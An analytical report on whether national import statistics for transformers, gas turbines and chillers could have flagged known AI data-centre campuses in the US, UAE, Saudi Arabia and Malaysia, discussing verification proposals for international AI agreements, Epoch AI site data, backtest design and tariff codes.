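# Testing whether equipment imports would have revealed known AI data centres

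## What the test asks and why known data centres are used

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of specialised chips on which companies train and run artificial intelligence systems. The largest draw as much electricity as a small city. To take in that power and remove the heat it produces, they need heavy equipment such as transformers, switchgear, chillers and, in some cases, gas turbines. Many countries import much of this equipment. Customs offices log each shipment, and statistical agencies publish the totals, usually by month. The purpose of the test is to find out whether someone watching only those totals would have known of today's large AI campuses before the owners announced them.

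The test uses known AI data centre campuses in the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. Because these campuses are known to exist, anyone can apply a rule for spotting data centres to trade figures from earlier years and check whether it would have identified them. This check is not possible for a data centre that its owner has kept secret.

### Undeclared facilities and limits on AI

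Several groups have drafted international agreements to limit the most powerful AI systems, and most of the drafts would do so by regulating hardware. Large-scale AI needs so much physical equipment that computing power is easier to monitor than data or algorithms, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fuller drafts. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps) and monitor those above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

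An undeclared facility is a data centre that a state or company does not report even though it has to, or would have to under such an agreement. Scher and colleagues worry most about the great powers. The United States and China must each be able to check that the other has declared everything, or suspicion of secret projects may cause the agreement to collapse. To find clusters, they propose using chip makers' sales records, satellite images that show electrical substations, and power-use monitoring.

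Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into keeping declared facilities within the rules, steering new chips into those facilities, and finding capacity that is already hidden. They conclude that the search for hidden capacity decides whether verification works, because without it inspectors see only what governments choose to show. They also expect this search to fail first as facilities shrink. According to figures they cite from the research group Epoch AI, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could be traced to an owner. The facilities Epoch AI had located housed only 15% of the 20.2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for after further tracing.

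### Customs data in the verification literature

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list customs data among the methods a government can use to look for AI data centres without the suspect's permission. They suggest looking for a sudden surge in imports of high-performance chips "or other critical components" into a region of concern, far beyond what its declared facilities need. They write that such a surge "would indicate non-compliance", which seems too strong. Electrical transformers could equally be for a new smelter, and chips could be stored in a warehouse before being shipped elsewhere.

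Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent Blue Lantern, a programme in which the US State Department checks individual arms exports before the licence, before shipment and after delivery. Those officials know the item and the buyer. Someone reading customs totals knows neither, so the precedent supports the idea less than it first appears to. The evasions that Wasil and colleagues name are making chips domestically and using older ones. Both work against monitoring of chips. Using older chips would backfire against monitoring of power equipment, because they do less computing per watt and a site full of them needs more transformers and cooling.

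Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that intelligence agencies look for a covert project's purchases of raw materials, chips and "other data center components". They rate the feasibility of this as high within a year, meaning that no major technical obstacle stands in the way, not that the search is likely to find anything. They hold most of their ratings with low confidence. An appendix advises governments to track chips and not to count on finding data centres. They think a state could hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which needs around 6 MW, but that searching for the buildings may work if only clusters above 50,000 chips are a concern. If equipment imports can reveal any data centres, they are presumably the ones above that size.

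Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the clearest mention of power and cooling equipment, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They point out that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so information from suppliers could help to reveal hidden data centres. By this they mean suppliers' public statements and private documents, which can name a customer, rather than national import figures. But they class it as only one of 15 supplementary mechanisms, which are either too narrow to settle any question alone or plainly open to evasion.

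Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, two of which include detecting illegal chip trade. Their comparison has no category for trade in transformers, chillers or turbines.

These are all only proposals, and none of these papers reports how often customs data would reveal a real facility or raise a false alarm. Some figures exist for other methods. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. When run on known sites, it found every one above 10 MW and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) proposes finding small hidden clusters by their flat, round-the-clock electricity use. In a check for false alarms, six of 796 metered buildings with an average load above 50 kW showed the same pattern.

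### From the grid to the chip, and the heat back out

Parshall also explains that power leaves the plant on transmission lines at 115 to 765 kilovolts, because less power is lost at high voltage, and reaches ordinary customers at a few hundred volts or less. A transformer lowers the voltage using a pair of coils around an iron core. In large transformers, the coils and core sit in a tank of oil that insulates them and carries off heat. Engineers state a transformer's capacity in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and one MVA carries slightly less than one megawatt of usable power.

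According to Parshall's figures, a cluster of 16 H100s draws about 26 kW with its cooling, or about as much as 20 American homes. Scaling this up to 100,000 chips, which Parshall does not do, gives roughly 160 MW. Cooling is probably more efficient at a large campus than in a hidden rack, so 130 MW may be closer. Both figures exceed the 10 to 100 MW that a neighbourhood substation handles, so a campus of this size usually connects directly to a transmission line and has its own substation with large transformers.

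Switchgear sits between the transformers and the chips. It consists of breakers and switches that connect circuits and cut them off during a fault. Smaller transformers beside each hall lower the voltage again. Batteries supply power for the seconds or minutes that diesel generators need to start. If the grid connection will come late or never, the developer may install gas turbines on the site. A site with turbines still needs switchgear and some transformers, though perhaps fewer of the largest kind.

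Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Air or water carries the heat to a chiller, which is a large refrigeration machine, and from there it goes outdoors, sometimes through a cooling tower. Parshall estimates that cooling adds 30% to 110% to the computers' power load. Larger data centres use more distinctive cooling equipment. At 10 MW, Koopmanschap and Barten expect rows of cooling towers or big water-cooled chiller plants. At 1 MW, they expect the same kind of air-cooled chillers that hospitals and hotels use, and at 100 chips, ordinary air conditioning on a shipping container.

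| Equipment | What it does | When it usually arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | Step transmission voltage down for the whole site | Once the substation's foundations are ready, months before power-on |
| Switchgear | Connects, isolates and protects circuits | With the substation, then hall by hall |
| Gas turbines | Generate power on the site | Before or alongside the first halls |
| Smaller transformers, batteries, diesel generators | Feed each hall and carry it through power cuts | As each hall nears completion |
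| Chillers and cooling towers | Move heat outdoors | Once the roof or concrete pads can bear them |
| Servers with AI chips | Do the computing | Last, when power and cooling work |

Builders depart from this sequence, but the broad order is hard to reverse because chips are the most expensive item and lose value while they sit unused. Power and cooling equipment can therefore, in principle, give warning before a site runs, but it may not do so before the site is announced. Delivery times for large power transformers have stretched to as long as five years from order to arrival, according to *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* by the Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for domestic manufacturing. A developer has to order early, but customs statistics record the transformer only when it reaches the port.

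### Tariff codes and trade statistics

An importer files a declaration for each consignment, giving its value, its origin, usually its weight or the number of units, and a Harmonized System (HS) code. The HS is the international classification of goods maintained by the World Customs Organization. Codes with more digits describe narrower categories. Chapter 85 covers electrical machinery, heading 8504 covers transformers and related devices, and subheading 8504.23 covers liquid-filled transformers rated above 10,000 kVA (10 MVA). Countries share the first six digits and may add more of their own. American import codes have ten digits (Conversable Economist, *How AI Boosts International Trade*, 2026).

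Customs codes don't record what goods will be used for. A transformer for a data centre has the same code as one for a desalination plant, so the codes need to be chosen with care. The exporting country also records the sale, which provides a second record of the same trade when the importing country publishes its data late or not at all. The United Nations collects both countries' records in its Comtrade database.

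Public customs statistics give one total per country, product code and month, without the buyer's name or the delivery address. At best, then, an alarm means that somebody in the country is building something large. An electricity company can narrow down the location further because it can measure power at many points in its network. Parshall recounts that by the early 2010s, illegal cannabis farms in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh a year, from perhaps 4,000 sites at the peak, each using about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters, used about 9,000 devices to narrow down where the missing power went, and cut the theft by over 80%.

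### Backtests and their four outcomes

A backtest runs a detection rule on past data, using only the information available at the time, to see whether it would have caught known events. Suppose a health office wants early warning of influenza from pharmacy sales of cough medicine. Its rule is to raise the alarm in any week when sales are 50% above normal for the season. The office tests the rule on ten past winters for which hospitals have since confirmed the outbreaks, going week by week and using only the sales figures received by each date. An alarm two weeks before hospital wards filled counts as a success, while one caused by a pharmacy chain's half-price sale counts as a false alarm. The office has to set the 50% threshold beforehand, because adjusting it to fit the same ten winters could make the rule look more accurate than it is.

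For data centres, imports correspond to the cough medicine, and the publicly documented campuses correspond to the confirmed outbreaks. The test then has one of four possible outcomes for each country and period.

| | Large AI build under way | No large AI build |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No alarm** | Miss | Correct silence |

A rule that raised an alarm every month would detect every campus but be useless. The test therefore needs controls, meaning countries and periods with no large AI build, to count false alarms. If a control country had a hidden data centre, a correct alarm there would be counted as false, but this seems unlikely for campuses of hundreds of megawatts.

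A hit also has to come in time. Warning time runs from the publication of the figures that trigger the alarm to the date the build became public, and it is negative if the build became public first.

A backtest cannot determine how many missed data centres are tolerable. In the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, the United States and the Soviet Union each had a number of yearly on-site inspections that it would accept. According to an article in War on the Rocks that applies the episode to AI, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would tolerate, rather than figures from seismologists.

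### Published work so far

A search in December 2026 found no published study that runs the whole test. That would mean applying a rule to data on power or cooling imports as they stood at the time, scoring the results against known AI data centres, and using controls to count false alarms.

Economists have studied similar trade data, but not to test whether it reveals known data centres. At the Federal Reserve, de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) find that data-centre construction has supported international trade since early 2025. Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed used a language model to sort more than 18,000 traded products by their link to AI. By his classification, AI-related goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025, and demand for cooling and ventilation equipment rose along with demand for computers, according to Fortune's *AI related imports add 200 billion to US trade deficit*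 (2026). Fortune reports growth of 73% since 2023, while the Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips* reports that AI-related imports more than doubled. The boom is clear in the totals on either figure. But these studies measure how a known boom affected trade. Inferring from trade data that a data centre is being built is harder, because other things also affect the same figures.

The closest thing to a backtest is Ramli's *Pattern Recognition of Artificial Intelligence Hardware in Global Trade Data*, which compares the value of a country's chip imports with the weight of its imports under heading 8419, a proxy for cooling equipment. The reasoning is sensible, since chips that arrive with cooling equipment probably stay and run, while chips that arrive without it are probably passing through. The execution is weaker because heading 8419 also covers industrial dryers and sterilisers,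 and Ramli sorts countries into types using the trade figures themselves, not a list of data centres known to exist. Ramli classes Southeast Asia as a region that assembles and packages chips for export and does not host the heavy cooling of working data centres. Malaysia does package many chips, but it also has some of the large AI builds that a detector should catch, and a measure that gives each country a single label cannot show both.

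## Listing the known data centres and dating each stage of their construction

A backtest needs a list of real data centre builds, with dates precise enough to show whether an alarm would have come early or late. The list can draw on evidence that would not have been available to the detection rule at the time, such as a satellite image bought in 2026 that shows when a building went up in 2024. It should not draw on trade figures, because the test would then partly compare imports with themselves.

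### Six dates for each campus

At least six dates matter for each campus: when the developer orders the heavy equipment, often before anything is visible on the ground; when crews break ground; when the equipment arrives, in batches as each hall nears completion; when the project becomes public, through an announcement or a newspaper report; when the first hall starts to run (first power); and when the last planned hall does (full power).

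Customs offices record only the arrival of equipment. Public sources cover that date poorly and almost never give order dates. Most of the dates below come from Epoch AI, which publishes a dated construction status and power capacity for each site. Its tables have no field for order, delivery or announcement dates, so an analyst has to infer arrival from photographs. For example, chillers visible on 28 June had reached the site by then, and any from abroad had cleared customs earlier.

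### Epoch AI's two datasets

Epoch AI keeps two lists. *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) describes the older one, which records clusters of AI chips. Its compilers searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer", used the language model GPT-4o to extract possible clusters from the articles, and looked up each one by hand. They estimate that the list covered 10% to 20% of the world's clusters by computing power in early 2025. De Soyres and colleagues cite this estimate in their Federal Reserve note. Coverage varies by company, from 43% for Meta to 10% for Amazon Web Services and none for Apple.

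The newer list, the Frontier Data Centers Hub, suits the test better because it tracks each site over time. Epoch AI launched it in November 2025 with 13 American sites and a year later counted 99 sites, with 15.7 GW of capacity for computing equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a site generally qualifies if it will reach about 100 MW when finished, though the threshold is lower outside the United States. Planned sites qualify only once construction has started and completion looks likely.

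Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the hub's coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That is well above the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, but their figure is older and based on the number of chips.

Chips aren't visible from above, so Epoch AI often estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment outside. Its analysts identify the type of unit, count the units and their fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They then divide the total by an allowance for heat from lights and power supplies to get the IT power, the power available to servers, storage and networking. They estimated 210.5 MW of cooling for one Google building in Omaha, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The water flow given in a permit for the building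 converts to about 212 MW.

IT power understates the load on a site's electrical equipment, so estimates of how many transformers a site needed should start from the power of the whole facility. Epoch AI calculates this by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW in total.

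Epoch AI reckons that four out of five of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For one Malaysian campus below, estimated at 473 MW, the true value could therefore easily be anywhere from 340 to 660 MW. The cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those comparisons, so errors at new sites may be larger. Misidentifying the cooling equipment causes larger errors. When Epoch AI's analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave an implausible estimate of 1.5 GW.

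The dates are also partly estimates. Epoch AI counts visible land clearing as the start of construction. It assumes by default that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Free satellite images arrive about every three days, weather permitting, but they are low-resolution, and high-resolution ones are sporadic. The hub has five high-resolution images of Abilene and one of Stargate UAE, from November 2025.

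### Satellite images, permits and company statements

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists, compares company claims with satellite images, including those for a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the builder, announced the project on 15 October 2024 and promised operation by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows foundations still being laid, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. By then Khazna had moved the completion date to December 2026.

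The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images good for tracking known sites but poor for finding new ones, since large data centres can look like other large buildings. Epoch AI usually starts instead from news, company announcements or other people's databases. *The New York Times*, for example, first alerted it to Amazon's sites in Mississippi. Epoch AI's researchers also found new Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for a nearby Meta campus in Ohio.

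American developers need air-quality permits for diesel generators and gas turbines, and the applications often list the number and capacity of the machines. Tax agreements, building permits and stock-exchange filings give further details. Far fewer of these records are online in other countries. Even in the United States, they can be wrong about what has been installed. Local permits allowed 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre which Elon Musk's company xAI built, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

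Company dates need the same caution. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction of Amazon's New Carlisle campus began in September 2024 and that the campus was "fully operational" in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first land clearing to February 2024, seven months before the reported start. It puts the campus at 398 MW in October 2025, about a fifth of the planned total.

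### Eight builds

The table gives IT power in megawatts, except for Ajman and Humain, where it gives the companies' own figures. "Planned" marks capacity that nobody has shown to be running. A dash means the sources used here give no date.

| Build | Ground broken | Public | Power or cooling equipment on site | First power | Running, late 2026 | Full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis, US | Apr 2024 | By Jul 2024 | By Aug 2024 (inferred from first power) | Aug 2024 (35 MW) | 340 | 340 |
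| New Carlisle, Indiana, US | Feb 2024 | – | – | Jun 2025 (398 MW) | 1,037 (part estimated) | 1,925 (planned, 2028) |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas, US | May 2024 | By Jan 2025 | Chillers by Jun 2025 | Sep 2025 (103 MW) | 824 (part estimated) | 824 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, US | Feb 2025 | – | Chillers and turbines by Sep 2025 | Oct 2025 (239 MW) | 1,246 | 1,531 (planned, 2027) |
| Khazna Ajman, UAE | By Oct 2024 | Oct 2024 | – | Due Dec 2026 | None confirmed | 100 (planned) |
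| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | Jun 2025 | May 2025 | First mechanical systems by Oct 2025 | 200 MW due Dec 2026 | None confirmed | 1,000 (planned, 2028) |
| Humain, Riyadh and Dammam, Saudi Arabia | By Aug 2025 | By Aug 2025 | – | Due Q2 2026, unconfirmed | None confirmed | Up to 100 at first (planned) |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Johor, Malaysia | Jun 2023 | – | – | By Dec 2024 (50 MW) | 473 (part estimated) | 473 |

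The 1,246 MW for Colossus 2 comes from Epoch AI's overview of late November 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, from August, and its ranking of early November both give 946 MW. At Abilene, Oracle had confirmed six of the eight buildings by September 2026, and Epoch AI inferred the other two from the pace of earlier ones. Epoch AI inferred the last 233 MW at Nusajaya in much the same way. Its *DayOne Nusajaya* leaves out three older buildings on the same campus, because only the later phase reportedly supports large-scale AI. Malaysian trade figures also include any equipment imported for those older buildings.

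G42, the parent company of Stargate UAE's developer, gave a later completion date than Epoch AI does. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported in October 2025 that G42 expected the site to reach its full gigawatt in three years, or late 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates January 2028. Epoch AI saw no sign of work beyond the first 200 MW in its latest detailed image of the site, from November 2025.

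Saudi Arabia's data centres are the least documented. Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025) reported in August that the state-backed company Humain had begun building in Riyadh and Dammam. *Humain Acquires 211 Plots in Saudi Arabia for Data Center Development* (Oladimeji, 2026) reported that AI racks were delivered in February 2026 to a Humain site that was still under construction. Racks normally come last, so power and cooling equipment for at least part of that site had probably arrived by then.

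Humain's later plans are far larger. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a deal to build a 500 MW data centre for xAI, and S&P Global puts the company's planned capacity near Riyadh and Dammam at 6.6 GW by 2034. These should stay off the list until somebody can date their construction, because it would be correct for a rule not to flag a data centre that nobody had started building.

American sites under construction create the opposite problem. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* describes a campus 20 km from the one in Abilene, with 1,400 MW planned and nothing running in July 2026. Steel framing began in January. Import figures may already include equipment for such a site before any of it is running. A compiler who lists only running data centres would then wrongly count an alarm triggered by that equipment as false.

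### What "in advance" means

At Abilene, an alarm based on import figures could count as very late or very early, depending on which date it is compared with. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists chillers in place at the first building by 28 June 2025. Suppose that they were imported and cleared customs in May, and that the May figures, published in early July, set off an alarm. The alarm would have come 13 months after crews began clearing the land and more than five months after the January 2025 announcement of Stargate (recorded by Baxtel, a directory of data centres), but nearly three months before first power and 16 months before the estimated date of full power.

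The warning time defined earlier runs to the date the build became public. It has a ceiling that no choice of threshold can raise:

warning time ≤ public date − (date the first equipment arrived + delay before the figures were published)

If the announcement comes before the equipment, the right-hand side is negative, and imports cannot reveal the campus early. The clearest example is Stargate UAE, which G42 and its partners announced in May 2025. Crews began clearing land in June, and tbreak, a technology news site, reported in October that the builders had procured the equipment with long delivery times and that the first mechanical systems had reached the site. At Ajman, the foundations were still incomplete six months after the announcement, so heavy electrical equipment is unlikely to have arrived before the announcement.

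Colossus 1 is the closest to an exception. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, work began on 24 April 2024 and the site had 35 MW running by 11 August. It was public by 9 July at the latest, when the Memphis utility published an annotated satellite image showing the substations. Equipment that arrived in late April or May might just have appeared in published import figures before then. But equipment for a site starting at 35 MW would also have had to stand out in the national totals of the world's largest economy.

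The table lacks a public date for three builds. The compiler has to find these dates in local newspapers, planning agendas or company releases before running the test. Choosing them afterwards would make it possible to favour dates that made the rule look good.

An undeclared facility would have no public announcement to measure against, and an inspector would want to know about it before the chips start running, so each build also needs a lead time measured to first power. That lead time can be short. In early September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2, where the turbines were in place but not fully connected. The site was running by 19 October. Monthly import statistics published several weeks late could easily have come out after that. The time from ground-breaking to first power was less than four months at Colossus 1, about eight at Colossus 2, roughly 16 at Abilene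 and New Carlisle, and at most 19 at Nusajaya. The slower builds leave more time for a warning.

At Abilene, a 200 MW substation built in 2022 and expanded in 2024 could power the first two buildings. If its original transformers were imported, they arrived about two years before crews cleared land for the AI halls. An alarm triggered by those imports in 2022 would have counted as false, even though the equipment ended up serving one of the largest AI campuses in the world.

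### Choosing the controls

The test needs to compare a country both with its own earlier years and with other countries in the same years. Earlier years make good controls because much stays the same, including the country's industries, climate and reliance on foreign equipment. But they don't account for worldwide changes. If transformer prices rise everywhere, the value of a country's imports goes up even when it buys no more transformers than before. Other countries in the same years control for such price rises and for any global rush to rebuild power grids.

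For Malaysia, the clean years probably end with 2022. Singapore lifted its ban on new data centres that January, but Fortune (2025) reports that developers still flocked to Malaysia, bringing more than $10 billion of data-centre investment in 2023 and three times as much in 2024. In the Gulf, the years up to 2023 look usable. The United States has no such clear break, because its cloud companies were building large data centres long before the AI boom. Conventional data centres need much the same transformers and chillers, so they can also set off alarms, which count as false under the definition used here.

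Choosing control countries takes more judgement. Oman and Kuwait are reasonable controls for the Gulf, as they share its heat, desalination plants and heavy spending on power. Vietnam or the Philippines could serve as a control for Malaysia. No close match exists for the United States. The European Union is closest in size, and de Soyres and colleagues found that its imports of servers, graphics cards and related parts had grown only slightly. Their figures stop in July 2025, so using the European Union as a control for 2026 would require checking more recent import data.

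Epoch AI's list misses so much capacity that a country's absence from it is weak evidence that the country isn't building AI data centres. Low server imports are better evidence, but countries that buy few servers may be investing little in general. They would then buy few transformers too, and the rule would appear to raise fewer false alarms than it really does. It is better to match control countries on growth in electricity demand first, and use server imports only to exclude countries that are clearly building AI data centres.

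### What the list leaves out

The five builds with confirmed or estimated capacity total about 3,900 MW, 88% of it American. That total is a quarter of the capacity Epoch AI tracks. China has no entry, although *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) credits it with 15% of the performance in the clusters dataset, behind the United States at about 75%. The records of Chinese clusters are too vague to date a build because Epoch AI withholds the clusters' names and rounds their figures to one significant digit, partly so that the owners won't take information offline.

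The listed sites are also unusually big. A rule that detects a gigawatt campus may well miss a 50 MW one, so a hit rate based on the largest builds would overstate how well the rule works. Adding smaller projects could make the list more balanced. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) has proposed financing the 60 MW first phase of a 120 MW campus in Malaysia, possibly in Johor. w.media's *Empyrion Digital tops out Phase 1 of maiden data center in Johor* describes a 200 MW campus with five equal phases, the first of which has been delayed from late 2026 to early 2027. The early phases of large campuses, such as the first 50 MW at Nusajaya, also help.

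Openness biases the test in both directions. Companies that want customers, loans and permits announce early, which pushes warning times below zero. They also have little reason to disguise their purchases, which makes their imports easier to detect. A government hiding a facility would make no announcement, but it might buy through several firms, misdescribe the goods or spread deliveries over years. None of the eight builds shows how well a rule would detect such purchases. The closest substitute may be the sites that Epoch AI found by accident, since they at least were not listed because of their own publicity.

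Cancelled projects are missing too, because Epoch AI leaves out planned sites that seem unlikely to be finished. If equipment for one of these projects had already been imported, any alarm it triggered would look false even though the build was real. A change of tenant matters much less, because the buildings need power and cooling whoever rents them. In March 2026, for example, Oracle and OpenAI dropped their plans to expand at Abilene, and Microsoft leased the two extra buildings.

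Finally, the eight builds are not all independent tests, because some share a national import series. The four American campuses, all under construction during 2025, share one series, and the two Emirati sites share another. That leaves four countries to score.

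## Which tariff codes to watch and how much one data centre should add

To score those four countries, an analyst has to choose which import series to use and estimate how large a jump one campus should cause in each before looking at the trade figures.

### Codes for transformers

Subheading 8504.23, for liquid-filled transformers above 10,000 kVA, is the best single code because it covers only large transformers, which few buyers need besides electricity companies, power stations, heavy industry and large data centres. According to Base's tariff reference page, *HTS 8504.23.00 Having a power handling capacity exceeding 10,000 kVA*, the United States splits the code further, at 60 and 100 MVA, and imported $322.7 million of goods under the whole subheading in January 2026. Equipment for a big campus should appear in the top category, above 100 MVA. *Dynamic Modeling of Transmission Networks,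 Grid-Following Inverters, and UPS-Based AI Data Centers* (2026) simulates a data centre that takes power at 230 kV and lowers it to 34.5 kV and then to 480 volts, with transformers rated at 250 MVA.

The four-digit heading, 8504, is much less useful. The UAE imported $1.32 billion of goods under it in 2023, according to TrendEconomy's *Annual International Trade Statistics by Country (HS)* (2024). Static converters, which turn alternating current into direct current or the reverse, made up 70% of that ($926 million). They include phone chargers and solar inverters as well as the battery backup systems in data centres. Large transformers made up 12% ($158 million). Doubling imports of large transformers would have raised the total for the heading by only 12%, the same as a 17% rise in converter imports.

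Importers declare the smaller transformers beside each hall under two more six-digit codes, 8504.22 for liquid-filled units of 650 to 10,000 kVA and 8504.34 for dry ones above 500 kVA. TrendEconomy puts Emirati imports in 2023 at only $16.5 million under the first code and $38 million under the second, so a large order would stand out more.

### Codes for gas turbines

Subheading 8411.82 covers gas turbines above 5,000 kW, excluding turbojets and turboprops. The broader heading 8411 includes those aircraft engines, so it is useless for this purpose in a country with big airlines. The UAE imported $5.05 billion under heading 8411 in 2022, according to the trade-data site OEC, while world trade in 8411.82 was only $5.91 billion that year, according to OEC's *841182 (Harmonized System 1992 for 6-digit)*. The UAE was not among the top five importers under 8411.82 in 2023, so it bought no more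 than the $279 million imported by the fifth-largest.

Jet engines account for most of the difference. The trade-data page *United Arab Emirates* puts the country's imports of large turbojets at $3.47 billion in 2019. A second page in the same series gives $740 million for parts of non-aircraft turbines. Those parts mostly keep existing power stations running.

Even the six-digit code, 8411.82, covers more than power-plant turbines. uktradeinfo's *Gas turbines of a power > 5.000 kW (excl. turbojets and turbopropellers)* shows that the British version has a separate line for civil aircraft engines above 5,000 kW, and turbines that drive pipeline compressors or ships can also fall under the code. The code also misses some turbines, because one that arrives on a common base with its generator counts as a generating set, under 8502.39. Mobile units like those developers rent while they wait for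 a grid connection may therefore never appear under 8411.82.

### Codes for chillers and liquid cooling

Chillers are harder to classify. Heading 8418 covers refrigerators, freezers, other refrigerating equipment and heat pumps, while air conditioners fall under heading 8415, according to WCO's *Harmonized System*. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a chiller from Canada* (2025) puts a centrifugal chiller, the kind common in large cooling plants, under 8418.69 and rejects the importer's proposed code, which was for parts of heading 8419 equipment.

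An older ruling, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of water chillers from Italy* (2003), put chillers under 8418.61. The 2007 revision of the Harmonized System rewrote that subheading to cover heat pumps, which probably explains why later decisions use a different code. But Japan Tariff Association's *HS Code 8418.61* still lists liquid chilling units there, presumably those that can also heat. The boundary with air conditioning has also moved. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *HQ 952808 Revoked; THERMACHILL Direct-Fired Absorption Chiller/Heater* (1998) overturned an earlier ruling and settled on 8418.69. Adding imports under 8418.61 and 8418.69 together is safest.

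The tariff database Tandom shows that code 8418.69 covers ice machines, drinking-water coolers and beer dispensers as well as chillers, so import totals for the code will include a good deal of catering equipment. The ten-digit American codes list centrifugal, reciprocating and absorption chillers separately. Chillers with screw compressors, which are common in air-cooled units, fall into a residual category.

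Liquid cooling equipment for AI chips falls under a different heading from ordinary chillers. A coolant distribution unit is a cabinet of pumps and heat exchangers that circulates fluid past the chips, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a Coolant Distribution Unit from Mexico* (2024) puts it under 8419.89. A product's name is not a reliable guide to its code, since the agency's *The tariff classification of a temperature control unit from South Korea* (2026) assigns the same code to an "electric chiller" for semiconductor work. Ramli's proxy for cooling, heading 8419, therefore covers coolant distribution units and cooling towers but misses ordinary chillers, at least under U.S. classification.

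| Code | Data centre equipment | Other goods under the code |
|---|---|---|
| 8504.23 | Large transformers | Transformers for grids, power stations and heavy industry |
| 8504.22, 8504.34 | Transformers beside each hall | Transformers for offices, factories and solar farms |
| 8411.82 | Gas turbines above 5,000 kW | Turbines for utilities, pipelines and ships |
| 8502.39 | Turbines shipped with their generators | Other generating sets |
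| 8418.61, 8418.69 | Chillers | Heat pumps, ice machines, water coolers |
| 8419.89 | Coolant distribution units, cooling towers | Industrial heating and cooling machinery |

### Large transformers for one campus

The expected value of a campus's transformer imports is:

import value = IT power × overhead ÷ power factor × spare capacity × price per kVA × share imported

The overhead factor accounts for cooling and everything else besides the servers. Epoch AI uses 1.2 and 1.4. *Dynamic Modeling of Transmission Networks, Grid-Following Inverters, and UPS-Based AI Data Centers* assigns 60% of the load to servers, 30% to cooling and 10% to the rest, which implies 1.67. The estimates here use 1.25. They also use a power factor of 0.95, which is the ratio of usable power to the transformer capacity it takes up. Spare capacity lets a site keep running when a transformer fails. A substation with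 three transformers, any two of which can carry the full load, has a spare-capacity factor of 1.5.

A campus with 1 GW of IT power needs about 1,970 MVA of transformer capacity (1,000 MW × 1.25 ÷ 0.95 × 1.5), or eight 250 MVA transformers. A 200 MW campus needs about 395 MVA, or two of them.

Prices are the weakest part of the calculation, because manufacturers usually quote for each job. A price guide from the vendor Taishan Transformer gives $200,000 to $400,000 for a 10,000 kVA unit, or $20 to $40 per kVA, although its price-per-kVA column lists $20 to $30. Energy Power Transformer's *5MVA Power Transformer Price in 2026* quotes $45,000 to more than $140,000 before shipping, or $9 to more than $28 per kVA, but a 5 MVA unit is too small for 8504.23. The American seller Giga Energy, which sells units of up to 100 MVA, prices substation transformers at $150,000 to "well over $2,000,000".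 If the top figure is for its largest unit, that is at least $20 per kVA.

These are sales pages, and none lists a price for a 250 MVA, 230 kV transformer. Larger units tend to cost less per kVA, but the extra insulation for high voltage and the current shortage raise the price. A range of $20 to $40 per kVA is a reasonable first estimate, though the 2026 price could easily be higher.

At those prices, a 1 GW campus that imported all its large transformers would add $39 million to $79 million to a country's imports, and a 200 MW campus would add $8 million to $16 million. Imports met an estimated 80% of American demand for power transformers in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Power transformers and distribution transformers will face supply deficits*. At that share, the American figures would be $32–63 million and $6–13 million. Countries also re-export some transformers. The UAE exported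 $53 million of large transformers in 2023, probably including some it had imported, so an analyst should subtract exports where a country publishes them.

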